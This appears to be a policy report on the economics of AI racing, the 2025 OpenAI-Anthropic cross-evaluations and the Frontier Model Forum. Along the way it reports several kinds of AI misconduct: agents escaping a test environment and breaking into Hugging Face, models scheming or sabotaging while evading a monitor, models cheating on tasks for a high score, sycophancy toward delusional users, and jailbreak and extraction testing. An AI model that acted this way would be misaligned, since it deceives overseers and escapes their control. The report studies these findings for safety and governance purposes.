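The starting game leaves out accidents. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the AI race shouldn't be treated as a prisoner's dilemma, because racing raises the risk of catastrophe so much that it isn't in a party's own interest. If so, T would fall below R in the formula, and nobody would need monitoring. Some executives' statements fit this view. In January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused, and Amodei said he would prefer that too.

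In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) worked out when fear of a disaster is enough to restrain two companies that care only about profit. In their model, each company chooses how fast to develop, from zero to a maximum speed, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced company is ahead of safety research, and it ends both companies' profits. A company that advances exactly as fast as safety research is "pacing".

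The result depends on the rate α at which a company's own progress raises its profit, the rate β at which its rival's progress lowers that profit, and the speed g of safety research as a share of full speed. If the risk of disaster is the same however far ahead the leader is, the companies can keep pacing together only if that risk is at least (1 − g)(α − β). Racing is no longer stable if the risk is above (1 − g)α. Between these two thresholds, the companies may end up either pacing or racing.

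Suppose, with made-up numbers, that developing at full speed raises a company's profit by 4% a month, a rival at full speed lowers it by 2%, and safety research moves at half of full speed. The two cutoffs are then 1% and 2% a month, or about 11% and 21% a year. Companies would have to believe the risk was very large before self-interest made them slow down. A company that expects the disaster to harm mostly other people would have to believe the risk was even larger.

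Fudenberg and Koh also asked what happens if a company's progress stays hidden until it releases a model. A company that secretly races for six months while its rival paces at half speed gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work, and keeps it after the rival responds. If the companies in the example also discount future profits at 3% a month, then at a disaster risk of 1.1% a month, joint pacing lasts only if hidden progress is discovered within about five months. At a risk of 1.5%, joint pacing lasts even if discovery takes up to 31 months. Embedded evaluators could shorten the delay, so they are most useful when the companies are only just worried enough to cooperate.

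However, this version assumes that hidden models create no risk until they are released. That leaves out one of the main dangers, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped from a test environment.

Faster detection can also make cooperation harder. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can stop developing but never restart, and that fear their rival may never stop. If each company can quickly learn whether its rival has stopped, it loses little by waiting for the rival to stop first. In one example with little trust, a plan to stop together on an agreed date failed when the average detection delay fell below about 2.3 units of time, but stopping first became worthwhile only when the delay fell below about 0.6 units. A joint body that moves companies only partway from secrecy to openness might therefore make cooperation harder where trust is low.

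### When it is dangerous to know a rival's strength

So far, this report has used "better information" to mean knowing whether a rival keeps its word. Companies also learn from shared tests how capable their rivals are, and that knowledge can have a different effect.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The teams also have a level of enmity. At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

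When the teams know each other's capability, the leading team's safety level depends on the size of its lead. At an enmity of 1, a team that leads by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, it can choose complete safety. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risk, and a disaster is likely mainly if every team is weak.

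The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. Under "large differences", capability ranges from 0 to 2, so it matters more than anything a team gains by dropping its precautions. Under "small differences", it ranges only from 0 to 0.5.

| What the teams know | Large differences, enmity 1 | Small differences, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 50% |
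| Only their own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both columns, but companies that test their own models can't remain ignorant, so the useful comparison for them is between the last two rows. More information makes a race more dangerous between bitter rivals and less dangerous between milder ones. Adding teams usually raises the risk too.

The teams in this race compete once, the winner takes everything, and nobody can make a promise or punish a broken one. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. In its model of competing states, luck also matters, and a number m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.5 wins 62% of the time when m = 1 and more than 99% of the time when m = 10.

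Rivals that learn each other's capability compete less if they find they are far apart, but cut back on safety if they find they are close. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, openness about capability is safer until m reaches 6 and more dangerous above that. At m = 6, a developer with a lead of 0.5 already wins about 95% of the time.

They illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961, American officials learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, while the United States had 40. Better information might have slowed that race. But when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, Americans learned that they had a close competitor, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to a delayed satellite project. These examples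 show what the two effects could look like, but they don't test the theory, because other explanations also fit.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that a close race makes the company behind more dangerous. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a study in which people chose between safe and unsafe development. The researchers varied the largest private risk that players faced and found, as the title indicates, that falling behind led to unsafe choices. If AI companies behave the same way, a shared capability test could do harm by showing a developer that it has dropped to third place.

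For AI, a lot depends on whether companies think a small lead could be decisive. Several developers now sell successful models at the same time, and customers can switch between them, which suggests m is low. But Anthropic's timeline puts recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, in early 2027. A company that believes this may think a lead of a few months will be decisive.

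Joint bodies can reduce the danger by limiting what they share. A neutral evaluator, like the inspectors of a compute limit, could report only whether an unreleased model met the agreed conditions, not how capable it is. That would raise q without revealing which developer is ahead.

### How strong the pressure is in late 2026

Nobody outside the companies can put reliable numbers into the formula. OpenAI and Anthropic are private, and Google's AI spending is part of Alphabet's accounts, as International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* points out. Time at the top of a capability ranking is a poor substitute because it doesn't measure revenue. The best measure of T would be how many customers a company wins while its rivals hold back, and how many it keeps once they catch up. By contrast, most US nuclear operators had local monopolies when they founded their safety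 institute in 1979, so they could hardly take each other's customers.

The planned share sales probably shorten the companies' time horizons. A company gets a better price for its shares if its revenue is growing quickly when it sells them, and it keeps the money even if an agreement collapses a year later. This both lowers d and raises T. Altman has suggested that OpenAI might delay its offering to focus on safety, which would ease this pressure for a while.

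Product launches continued after the chief executives called in September for a slowdown. On 7 October Anthropic made Claude Haiku 5.5 generally available, saying it costs about 75% less to run than its predecessor, and OpenAI began rolling out a new GPT-6 interface for ChatGPT. Google Cloud announced a workplace agent the next day. The companies may still have meant to slow down, because cheaper models and better interfaces don't necessarily advance the frontier. Companies that can still compete in these ways lose less by holding back their most capable models, so R may be higher than it seems.

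### Companies that never made the promise

The three companies planning the standards authority do not include Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. Whether outsiders ruin an agreement depends partly on where their sales come from. In the first table, the outsider gained only when A and B held back, and the required q rose to 75%. If the outsider took the same sales even when A and B raced, P would fall from 1 to 0 along with R, and the required q would be about 38%. A developer that loses customers to a cheap Chinese model whether or not it keeps its promise has less reason to break the promise because of those losses.

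Developers outside an agreement can also catch up. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download, about four months after OpenAI previewed o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. That short lag suggests that American companies could lose their lead if they paused for six months.

That may be too pessimistic, because followers learn a lot from leaders. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. At first, the follower gets 81% of its progress from the leader's advances. When the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn from it, and needs twelve months to close the six-month gap. A follower with as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months.

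The time available also shrinks as the follower adds chips. In Gan's example, both countries agree to pause development but keep expanding their data centres. After two years, a follower that secretly resumed could catch up in less than six months instead of twelve. The other side would have to monitor it more closely, and after about 19 months the monitoring would cost more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. The numbers are assumptions about two governments, and companies might differ a lot. But the example suggests that a release norm with no limit on computing power could become harder to keep each year.

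An outsider that is close behind might not act recklessly. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when states deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. Members could use this by agreeing to hold back only while every outsider remains some distance behind. This rule would limit their losses, but it would also let one ambitious outsider end the agreement.

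### Customers and courts as a reason for restraint

Some people doubt that competition works against safety. Zuckerberg, for example, claims that developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace. Businesses don't want a model that leaks their data or deletes their files, and a developer whose product causes harm may have to pay damages. Askell and colleagues also count market forces and liability law among the existing incentives to develop AI responsibly.

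These incentives could change the game substantially. Suppose that racing alone carries a 5% chance of an accident that costs the developer 30 in damages and lost customers. The expected value of T falls from 5 to 3.5, and the required q falls from 25% to about 6%. At a 7% chance of an accident, T falls to 2.9, less than the 3 that A earns by keeping its promise. Both companies could then hold back without checking on each other.

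This argument's weakness is that it assumes the developer bears the losses its model causes. Customers punish faults that they notice and that hurt them, but they may still buy a model that helps someone attack others. Courts can make a developer pay for harm to strangers, but often years later and never more than the company owns. Fudenberg and Koh argue that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies took any of society's losses into account. Liability is one way to make them do so.

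Shared tests could help safer developers win more customers if the companies published comparable results. A hospital choosing between two models could then see which one resists attacks better. The developer with the worse result would have the most reason to object to publication and might prefer a joint body that keeps its findings private.

If customers and courts already make restraint profitable, an agreement to hold back would be what Downs and colleagues call shallow, because it would require little that developers wouldn't do anyway. An agreement would be a harder test of cooperation if it covered a model that customers want to buy and that mainly endangers other people.

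## OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models, 2025

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran in-house safety tests on models that the other company already sold. OpenAI called this the first major exercise of its kind between AI labs. Almost a year and a half has passed since then, so the two companies have had more time to reach a later agreement on compute or release than developers whose joint work began in 2026.

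### What the companies agreed to do

The companies published separate reports on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) covers Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI (2025) covers its tests of Anthropic's models.

Each company selected tests it had already written for its own models, changed them very little, and ran them on the other's models through the public API. Both companies relaxed some of the safety filters that sit outside the model, so that the tests would show how the model itself behaved. They exchanged results before publishing to make major misunderstandings less likely. Bowman and colleagues thank Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an independent evaluation group, for helping to arrange the exercise.

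| | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| The other company's models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Main subjects | Help with misuse, flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation, hidden sabotage | Conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, invented facts, scheming |

For comparison, each company also ran its tests on its own models in the table. Newer models have since replaced all six. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August 2025, before the reports came out, and by December 2026 outside testers were comparing models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. The 2025 scores are therefore useful mainly as evidence about testing a rival.

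### Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models

Anthropic put most of its work into an automated auditor. A version of Claude Opus 4 that does not refuse requests played the users and made up the settings, starting from 250 short scenarios. A second copy of Claude Opus 4 read the conversations and scored them on measures such as how much the tested model had helped with something harmful. It was not told which model it was scoring, although the replies occasionally revealed this. Each score averaged about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns, or roughly 26,000 replies from the tested model.

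Bowman and colleagues found no severely misaligned model from either company, and judged that o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse. When their instructions encouraged it, they often went along with clearly harmful requests, usually with little pretext from the user. Claude Opus 4 sometimes complied too, but resisted more.

All the models except o3 were sometimes sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. In the worst cases, a model encouraged a simulated user who seemed delusional, usually after a few turns of disagreeing and suggesting help. A single-question test would have missed this, which is a good reason to test with long conversations even though they cost more to run.

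Some results depended on Anthropic's tools. Anthropic's auditor sent commands as plain text, in a format built for Claude, instead of the method OpenAI provides. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with these commands in about 6% of all conversations. In a separate test, models had to complete a harmful side task while avoiding detection by a monitoring model. The Claude models succeeded much more often, but Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the gap to their own software, which discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns.

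Results also changed with the method. Anthropic ran a different auditor 50 times on each model, letting it look for weaknesses without a list of scenarios, and o3 did no better than the Claude 4 models. If a release norm had required a model to resist misuse better than Claude, o3 might have passed with one auditor and failed with the other.

### OpenAI's tests of Anthropic's models

OpenAI began with the instruction hierarchy, the order in which a model should obey conflicting instructions. For example, a product's operator should normally outrank its users. In one test, the operator gave the model a password to keep secret and simulated users tried to extract it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores. The Claude models also did slightly better than o3 when users tried to talk a model out of the operator's rules over several turns. But OpenAI's testers had originally written those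 conversations to exploit weaknesses in particular models, so the test may have missed weaknesses that only Claude had.

The jailbreak tests used 60 questions that a model should refuse, each disguised in roughly 20 ways. One disguise was to ask how people had done something harmful in the past. The main score covers only the worst tenth of the attempts. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's staff read a large sample of the errors and concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader. The grader tended to mark blunt refusals as safe and tactful ones as failures, and the Claude models gave more tactful refusals.

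A score based on the worst tenth of answers magnifies grading mistakes. Suppose a model handles all 1,200 attempts safely, but the grader marks 30 of its answers as completely harmful. The average over all attempts would be 97.5%. If the score instead covers only the worst tenth of the whole set, those 30 mistakes are among just 120 answers, and the score falls to 75%. Two companies could agree on the questions and the pass mark and still dispute such a result.

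The hallucination tests measured how often models made up facts. OpenAI switched off web search because models that can use it get nearly everything right. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far less often, so they gave more right answers but also more wrong ones. On one set of short factual questions, the ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and the Claude models. If two models each get half of their answers right, one that answers 30 questions out of 100 gives 15 wrong answers, and one that answers all 100 gives 50. Whether the first model is better depends on what its users need. According to iAfrica, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba thought the right balance was somewhere between the two companies' models. Developers would have to agree on that balance before they could set a pass mark for a shared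 standard.

To test for scheming, OpenAI and Apollo Research had built 13 situations in which a model could gain by deceiving people. In one, a supervisor gives the model a restricted tool only if it promises not to use it, and the test records whether it keeps the promise. OpenAI ran each situation 100 times per model and averaged the scheming rates. A model that schemed in 65 runs of one situation and never in the other 12 would average 5%, the same as one that schemed in 5 runs of every situation, so OpenAI also counted the situations in which each model schemed rarely or never.

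The two companies' models differed very little, even though OpenAI had designed nearly all the situations to catch misbehaviour in its own smaller reasoning models. Sonnet 4 and o3 misbehaved least often. But o3 and Opus 4 sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they might be taking a test, which makes good behaviour harder to interpret.

### What each side risked

The companies tested only models already on sale, so they revealed little to each other that was secret. Neither report describes any exchange of training data or training methods. The companies also did not promise to delay or withdraw a model that did badly.

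OpenAI had slightly more access than Anthropic. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and those steps can reveal a plan to deceive. Anthropic could not run tests that needed the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, whereas OpenAI's report quotes passages of Opus 4's reasoning. The difference probably comes from what each company's API normally showed rather than a special concession by Anthropic.

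Relaxing the filters was a small concession, since each company could presumably restore them for its rival at any time. Each took a larger risk with its reputation by letting a competitor publish a list of its models' faults. The timing was bad for OpenAI. The same week, the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued the company, claiming that ChatGPT's responses had encouraged his suicide, as iAfrica reported. Anthropic's report described OpenAI models that encouraged distressed users in false beliefs.

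Several things limited the damage. Press accounts such as Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* presented the faults as being on both sides, which they were. Each company also held the other's results before publication, so an unfair report would have invited one in return. Both could also point to newer models. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 had improved on sycophancy and misuse, and Anthropic reported progress on the same problems in Claude Opus 4.1.

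A company that never intended to hold back a model could have accepted these terms, so by the reasoning in the earlier trust example, the exercise should have changed each side's view of the other only a little. The reports do give some reason to think that the two safety teams would judge a rival honestly. Anthropic wrote that an OpenAI model behaved as well as its own or better, and OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's models were slightly better at handling conflicting instructions. Each also described flaws in its own tests that had made the other's models look worse. Honest judging would help if the companies ever needed a shared test for a release norm, but it doesn't show that either would give up sales when a model failed.

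The exercise may also have reflected existing ties more than it created new ones. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, so some of the people involved may well have known each other. Two companies without that history might have found it harder to start a similar exercise.

### The dispute over access to Claude

On 1 August 2025, after the tests but before the reports came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude through the API. Anthropic spokesman Christopher Nulty told Wired that OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, before GPT-5 launched. He called this "a direct violation of our terms of service" (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*).

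Anthropic's terms bar customers from reverse engineering its models or using them to develop competing products. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, Wired reported that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools. OpenAI replied that it had used the access for benchmarking, which is standard in the industry, and for improving safety. Anthropic said it would still let OpenAI use Claude for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

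Both accounts could be true. Suppose OpenAI's engineers give Claude and an unfinished GPT-5 the same 500 programming tasks. The results would show which model writes safer code, and also where GPT-5 needs more training to win Claude's customers. Anthropic's terms distinguish between these purposes, but the requests look the same to Anthropic either way. It could detect heavy use much more easily than it could tell what OpenAI did with the answers. A cross-testing contract could partly address this problem by naming the staff who may run tests and requiring them to delete the data afterwards.

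The dispute also came when competition between the two companies was most intense, with GPT-5 about to launch. Even so, they published their reports together less than four weeks later. This is weak evidence that safety teams can keep working together while their employers are in a dispute, because the tests were already complete and only publication remained. Pulling out would also have made either company look bad.

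### Hopes for a second round

Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic who co-wrote its report, said he hoped joint testing would become a "regular practice". Zaremba called for safety standards across the industry. According to iAfrica, both companies planned to extend joint testing and hoped that Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta would start similar work.

In Anthropic's more reserved report, Bowman and colleagues welcomed the precedent but expected closely coordinated tests to remain "a small part" of Anthropic's safety testing. Such tests took a lot of organising and often needed people who knew the other company's models well. Publishing the tests for anyone to use would reach more developers with less effort. OpenAI had found its tests fairly straightforward to run, but thought common tools and standards would make another round easier.

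By early December 2026, neither company had announced a second round, and no third developer was publicly known to have joined the cross-testing. The nearest thing to a second round was a binding deal the two companies discussed earlier that year, which excluded unreleased models, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. The deal would have made the arrangement more formal, but access would have been about as limited as in 2025.

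Press accounts disagree about what became of the deal. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026), published on 22 September 2026, described the negotiations as ongoing. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the companies had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons". Neither writer had sources inside the companies. Rai relied on The Information's report, and Ehsan on a podcast's summary of news coverage. Ehsan's version fits The Information's report better, since that report said the companies had "neared" a deal and placed it in "the recent past", but the talks could have lapsed and then resumed.

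Nobody has published the reason for the failure, if it was a failure. Ehsan suggests two obstacles, distillation and legal liability. In distillation, a company trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. A tester who can send a rival's model thousands of questions could collect answers for this purpose, which may be why the draft included a promise not to keep data. As for liability, a rival's written warning that a model is dangerous could be used in court against a developer that released it anyway. Musk made the same point when he proposed cross-testing in September.

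Fear of liability might keep companies from agreeing to test each other's models, but once a test has taken place, the same fear would give the developer a strong reason to delay a model that failed. Cross-testing could then work much like a release norm even if nobody had signed one, and a company's lawyers may advise against it for that reason.

### What developers did instead

In September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026). This brought in a third developer, but Lehane was describing cooperation in general, and there is no sign that Google DeepMind tested the others' models or let them test its own.

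In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to closer inspection by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which don't sell competing models (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). The agreements give them access that Anthropic did not have when it tested OpenAI's models in 2025. Depending on the assessment, their staff can see source code, training data and saved versions of models from different stages of training. Apollo will also examine some models that OpenAI has not yet released.

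Apollo's role in both efforts suggests that the 2025 exercise may have helped, but other explanations are stronger. OpenAI was under pressure after the Hugging Face break-in, and it said the new assessments would support its commitments under the White House accord. It had also worked with outside evaluators for years. The change fits Bowman and colleagues' view that coordinated testing between rivals would remain a small part of all testing. Developers still do most testing internally, according to Kumari in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

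Outsiders can also compare rival models without an agreement between the developers. On 1 December 2026, UA.News reported that Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI models, had measured how often they cheat on a task to get a high score. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places, with GPT-6.2 Astra cheating in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios. Gray Swan says that it pays for its public assessments itself and controls the conclusions. However, it cannot test models with the filters relaxed, as OpenAI and Anthropic did for each other, without the developers' help.

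The two companies' leaders showed little sign of growing trust. In February 2026 Altman and Amodei refused to hold hands for a group photograph with India's prime minister (Murgia, *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*). That year Anthropic also weakened its pledge to halt or withhold models that it could not make safe in advance, citing pressure from competitors and a lack of faith in unilateral promises. The joint tests had not made Anthropic confident enough in its rivals' restraint to keep the pledge, though the decision does not show that it distrusted OpenAI in particular.

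## The Frontier Model Forum, 2023-2026

The Frontier Model Forum is a standing body with six members and more than three years of work, whereas the 2025 cross-tests were a single exercise between two companies. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft launched the Forum on 26 July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. If regular cooperation on easy matters leads rivals to harder agreements, the Forum's members should be among the first to reach them.

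### Members, money and powers

The Forum admits companies that can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a developer a few months behind the leader can still qualify. The law and policy journal Just Security points out that Musk's xAI (also called SpaceXAI) is not a member, and neither is any start-up or smaller company.

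Members' fees fund the Forum. Its revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025 (Frontier Model Forum, *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, 2025), a tiny fraction of the cost of training one frontier model. Each member has one seat on the board. Judging by their job titles, five of the six board members in that report work in policy, global affairs or responsible AI, and none runs a research division. They can build ties between companies, but they probably don't decide when to release a model.

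In its 2023 launch text, *Our purpose*, the Frontier Model Forum promised an advisory board of people with a range of backgrounds. It still promised one on its website in 2024, but its current governance description mentions only the members' own board and the executive director, Chris Meserole.

The Forum is not allowed to lobby, so it can't campaign for a law that would bind both its members and their competitors. When Meserole testified to Congress in June 2026, he said he would not argue for specific policy measures. The Forum also has no announced power to inspect a member, fine it or delay a release.

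The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* sets one condition of entry that concerns releases. Companies must show that they have safety reviews which "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment". But each company runs its own review and decides what counts as failing, so a member could meet this condition without ever delaying a release.

### Reports, research grants and ratings

By September 2026 the Forum had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, according to its *Publications*. Many cover testing models for biological or cyber dangers and setting thresholds, the capability levels at which a developer should do more to protect a model.

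The biosafety work went furthest towards a common standard. A brief of March 2025 sorted test results into those that developers should publish, those they should share only with trusted experts and those they should keep private. Another, in May, described an emerging consensus on the point at which a model's biological abilities may call for further tests or stronger safeguards. Negotiators could use such a threshold in a release norm, but it marks when a developer should do more work, not when it should hold a model back. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), published in June, left open how much risk is acceptable in return for a model's benefits, which negotiators would have to settle to agree on a release norm.

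Only one title, *Measuring Training Compute* (May 2024), concerns computing power. It could help negotiators define a compute limit, but the Forum has published nothing on such limits.

The Forum also runs the AI Safety Fund, which its founders set up with several philanthropies. The fund gave about $9.2 million to 23 recipients in two rounds of grants. The projects it supported include a 322-question test on practical problems in virology, which safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can use.

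In autumn 2026 the Forum released a scale for rating jailbreaks, the techniques that get a model past its safeguards. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave complains from his experience of testing developers' models that they often dispute how serious a reported jailbreak is and set their own timetable for fixing it. A common scale could reduce disagreements about seriousness, but not about timetables. The Forum's scale covers only cyberattacks. It scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four measures: how much ability an attacker gains (which counts most), how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find.

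That gain depends on what attackers could already do without the jailbreak, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. A jailbreak might score 3 because it gives attackers an ability that no other tool offers. If a competitor then releases an unprotected model with the same ability, the score could drop to 0, even though the first model is as vulnerable as before. The scale is a sensible way to decide which faults to fix first, but a release norm that relied on it would loosen whenever a careless developer released something dangerous. The Forum cautions that a score of 0 doesn't make a jailbreak harmless, and it advises against relying on this first version yet.

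Executives from five of the six members praised the scale in the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, but nobody from Meta did. Government pressure may have contributed to the scale. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), Anthropic had proposed an industry scale on 30 June, when it brought back Claude Fable 5 after export controls briefly forced it to suspend the model.

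### The information-sharing agreement of 2025

In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share safety information, after about a year of work with their lawyers and technical experts. Before that, the Forum had arranged smaller exchanges. For example, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies.

The agreement covers information about weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as signs that someone is trying to break in and steal a model; and "capabilities of concern", such as skill at hacking or at helping to make biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all tied to safety or security. A company that learns of a jailbreak from a rival may use it to build a test or a filter. The Forum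 says its legal and technical arrangements keep the exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with competition law.

Sharing is voluntary, so a member can withhold its most embarrassing faults. Reports of dangerous new capabilities are the most sensitive category, because they also show competitors how advanced a company's model is. Models of AI races suggest that this knowledge can calm rivals who are far apart in capability and alarm those who are close.

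Members want to keep this sharing separate from incident reports to governments. The Forum warns that companies will limit what they tell each other if taking part exposes them to reporting requirements. The concern is fair, but the separation also means that outsiders learn little about whether the agreement works. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* said that members had shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, but not how many or who supplied them. The full agreement isn't public either, as a commenter noted in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders can't tell whether or how members enforce it.

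An outside test suggests that sharing information doesn't ensure that companies fix known weaknesses. In July 2026 the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of widely reusable jailbreaks in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and none in the Anthropic and OpenAI models it tested, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). FAR.AI built its attacks from publicly documented techniques, so Google probably didn't lack information. The agreement leaves each company to decide how much to spend on fixes.

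### Sharing evidence of copying, April 2026

On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors that copied their models. These competitors use distillation, a method companies also use to make cheaper "student" versions of their own "teacher" models. The Forum calls distillation "adversarial" when someone uses it on another company's model in violation of that company's terms of service.

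Sharing helps because a copier can spread its requests across several developers. Suppose it opens 300 accounts with each of three developers and pays for them all with the same few bank cards. A developer that notices ten suspicious accounts can pass on the card details, and the other two can then find hundreds more without any of the three revealing anything about its own models.

The companies had a safety argument for this. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* explained that February that a student model can pick up its teacher's abilities but not its safeguards. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) told Congress that anyone can misuse such a model once its developer releases it openly. There is also a commercial argument, since a copier gets cheaply what the original developer spent a great deal to build, and then competes with it.

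*The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), published by FDD, a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China, treated the sharing of evidence about copying as a sign that the threat had begun to turn rivals into allies. A common commercial interest explains it better. Each company gains when the others catch copiers, and none has to rely on the others to forgo sales. A company unwilling to join a release norm would therefore share evidence almost as readily as a willing one. For example, if half of all companies are willing to hold back models when others do, and 95% of those and 90% of the rest would share evidence of copying, then seeing a company share it raises the chance that the company is willing from 50% to only 51%.

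Each company had to trust the others to keep its evidence confidential. But only eight months earlier, Anthropic had accused OpenAI of misusing Claude and cut off its access.

It is unclear how far the cooperation went. FDD described it as a plan the companies had announced, whereas Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources. Just Security cites distillation as a case where fear of competition law prevents a coordinated response. Two months after the Bloomberg report, Meserole told Congress that clearer guidance on what companies may share about distillation would be "especially valuable".

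Even if the sharing does not create trust, it could reduce the sales developers lose by holding back. In the repeated game described earlier, losing sales to an outsider raised the chance of detection needed to sustain restraint from 25% to 75%. If blocking copiers won back half of those sales, the required chance would fall to about 42%. But a company that calls Chinese developers a security threat also gives itself a reason to keep racing.

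### What the members promised, and what they changed

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, protect trained models from theft and report publicly on what the models could do. They also promised to set up or join a forum for developing shared safety standards, and four of the companies launched the Frontier Model Forum five days later. So the Forum exists partly because of a promise to the government. None of the eight commitments required a company to delay a model that did badly in tests.

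That September Anthropic went further on its own, publishing its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it pledged to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. OpenAI published a safety framework in December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

Later that month, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below them. Each company sets its own thresholds, so although the promise resembles a release norm, a company can satisfy it by setting them high, or loosen them later without formally breaking it. Downs and colleagues would call this a shallow agreement until someone showed that it had changed a decision.

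Over the next year three Forum members published frameworks that would let them do less if competitors did less.

| Developer and date | When it may relax its safeguards | What it promises in return |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival reaches, or is about to reach, a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards | To acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
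| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar protections | Nothing specific |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | To confirm that the risk has changed, say so publicly, avoid adding meaningfully to it and stay more protective than the rival |

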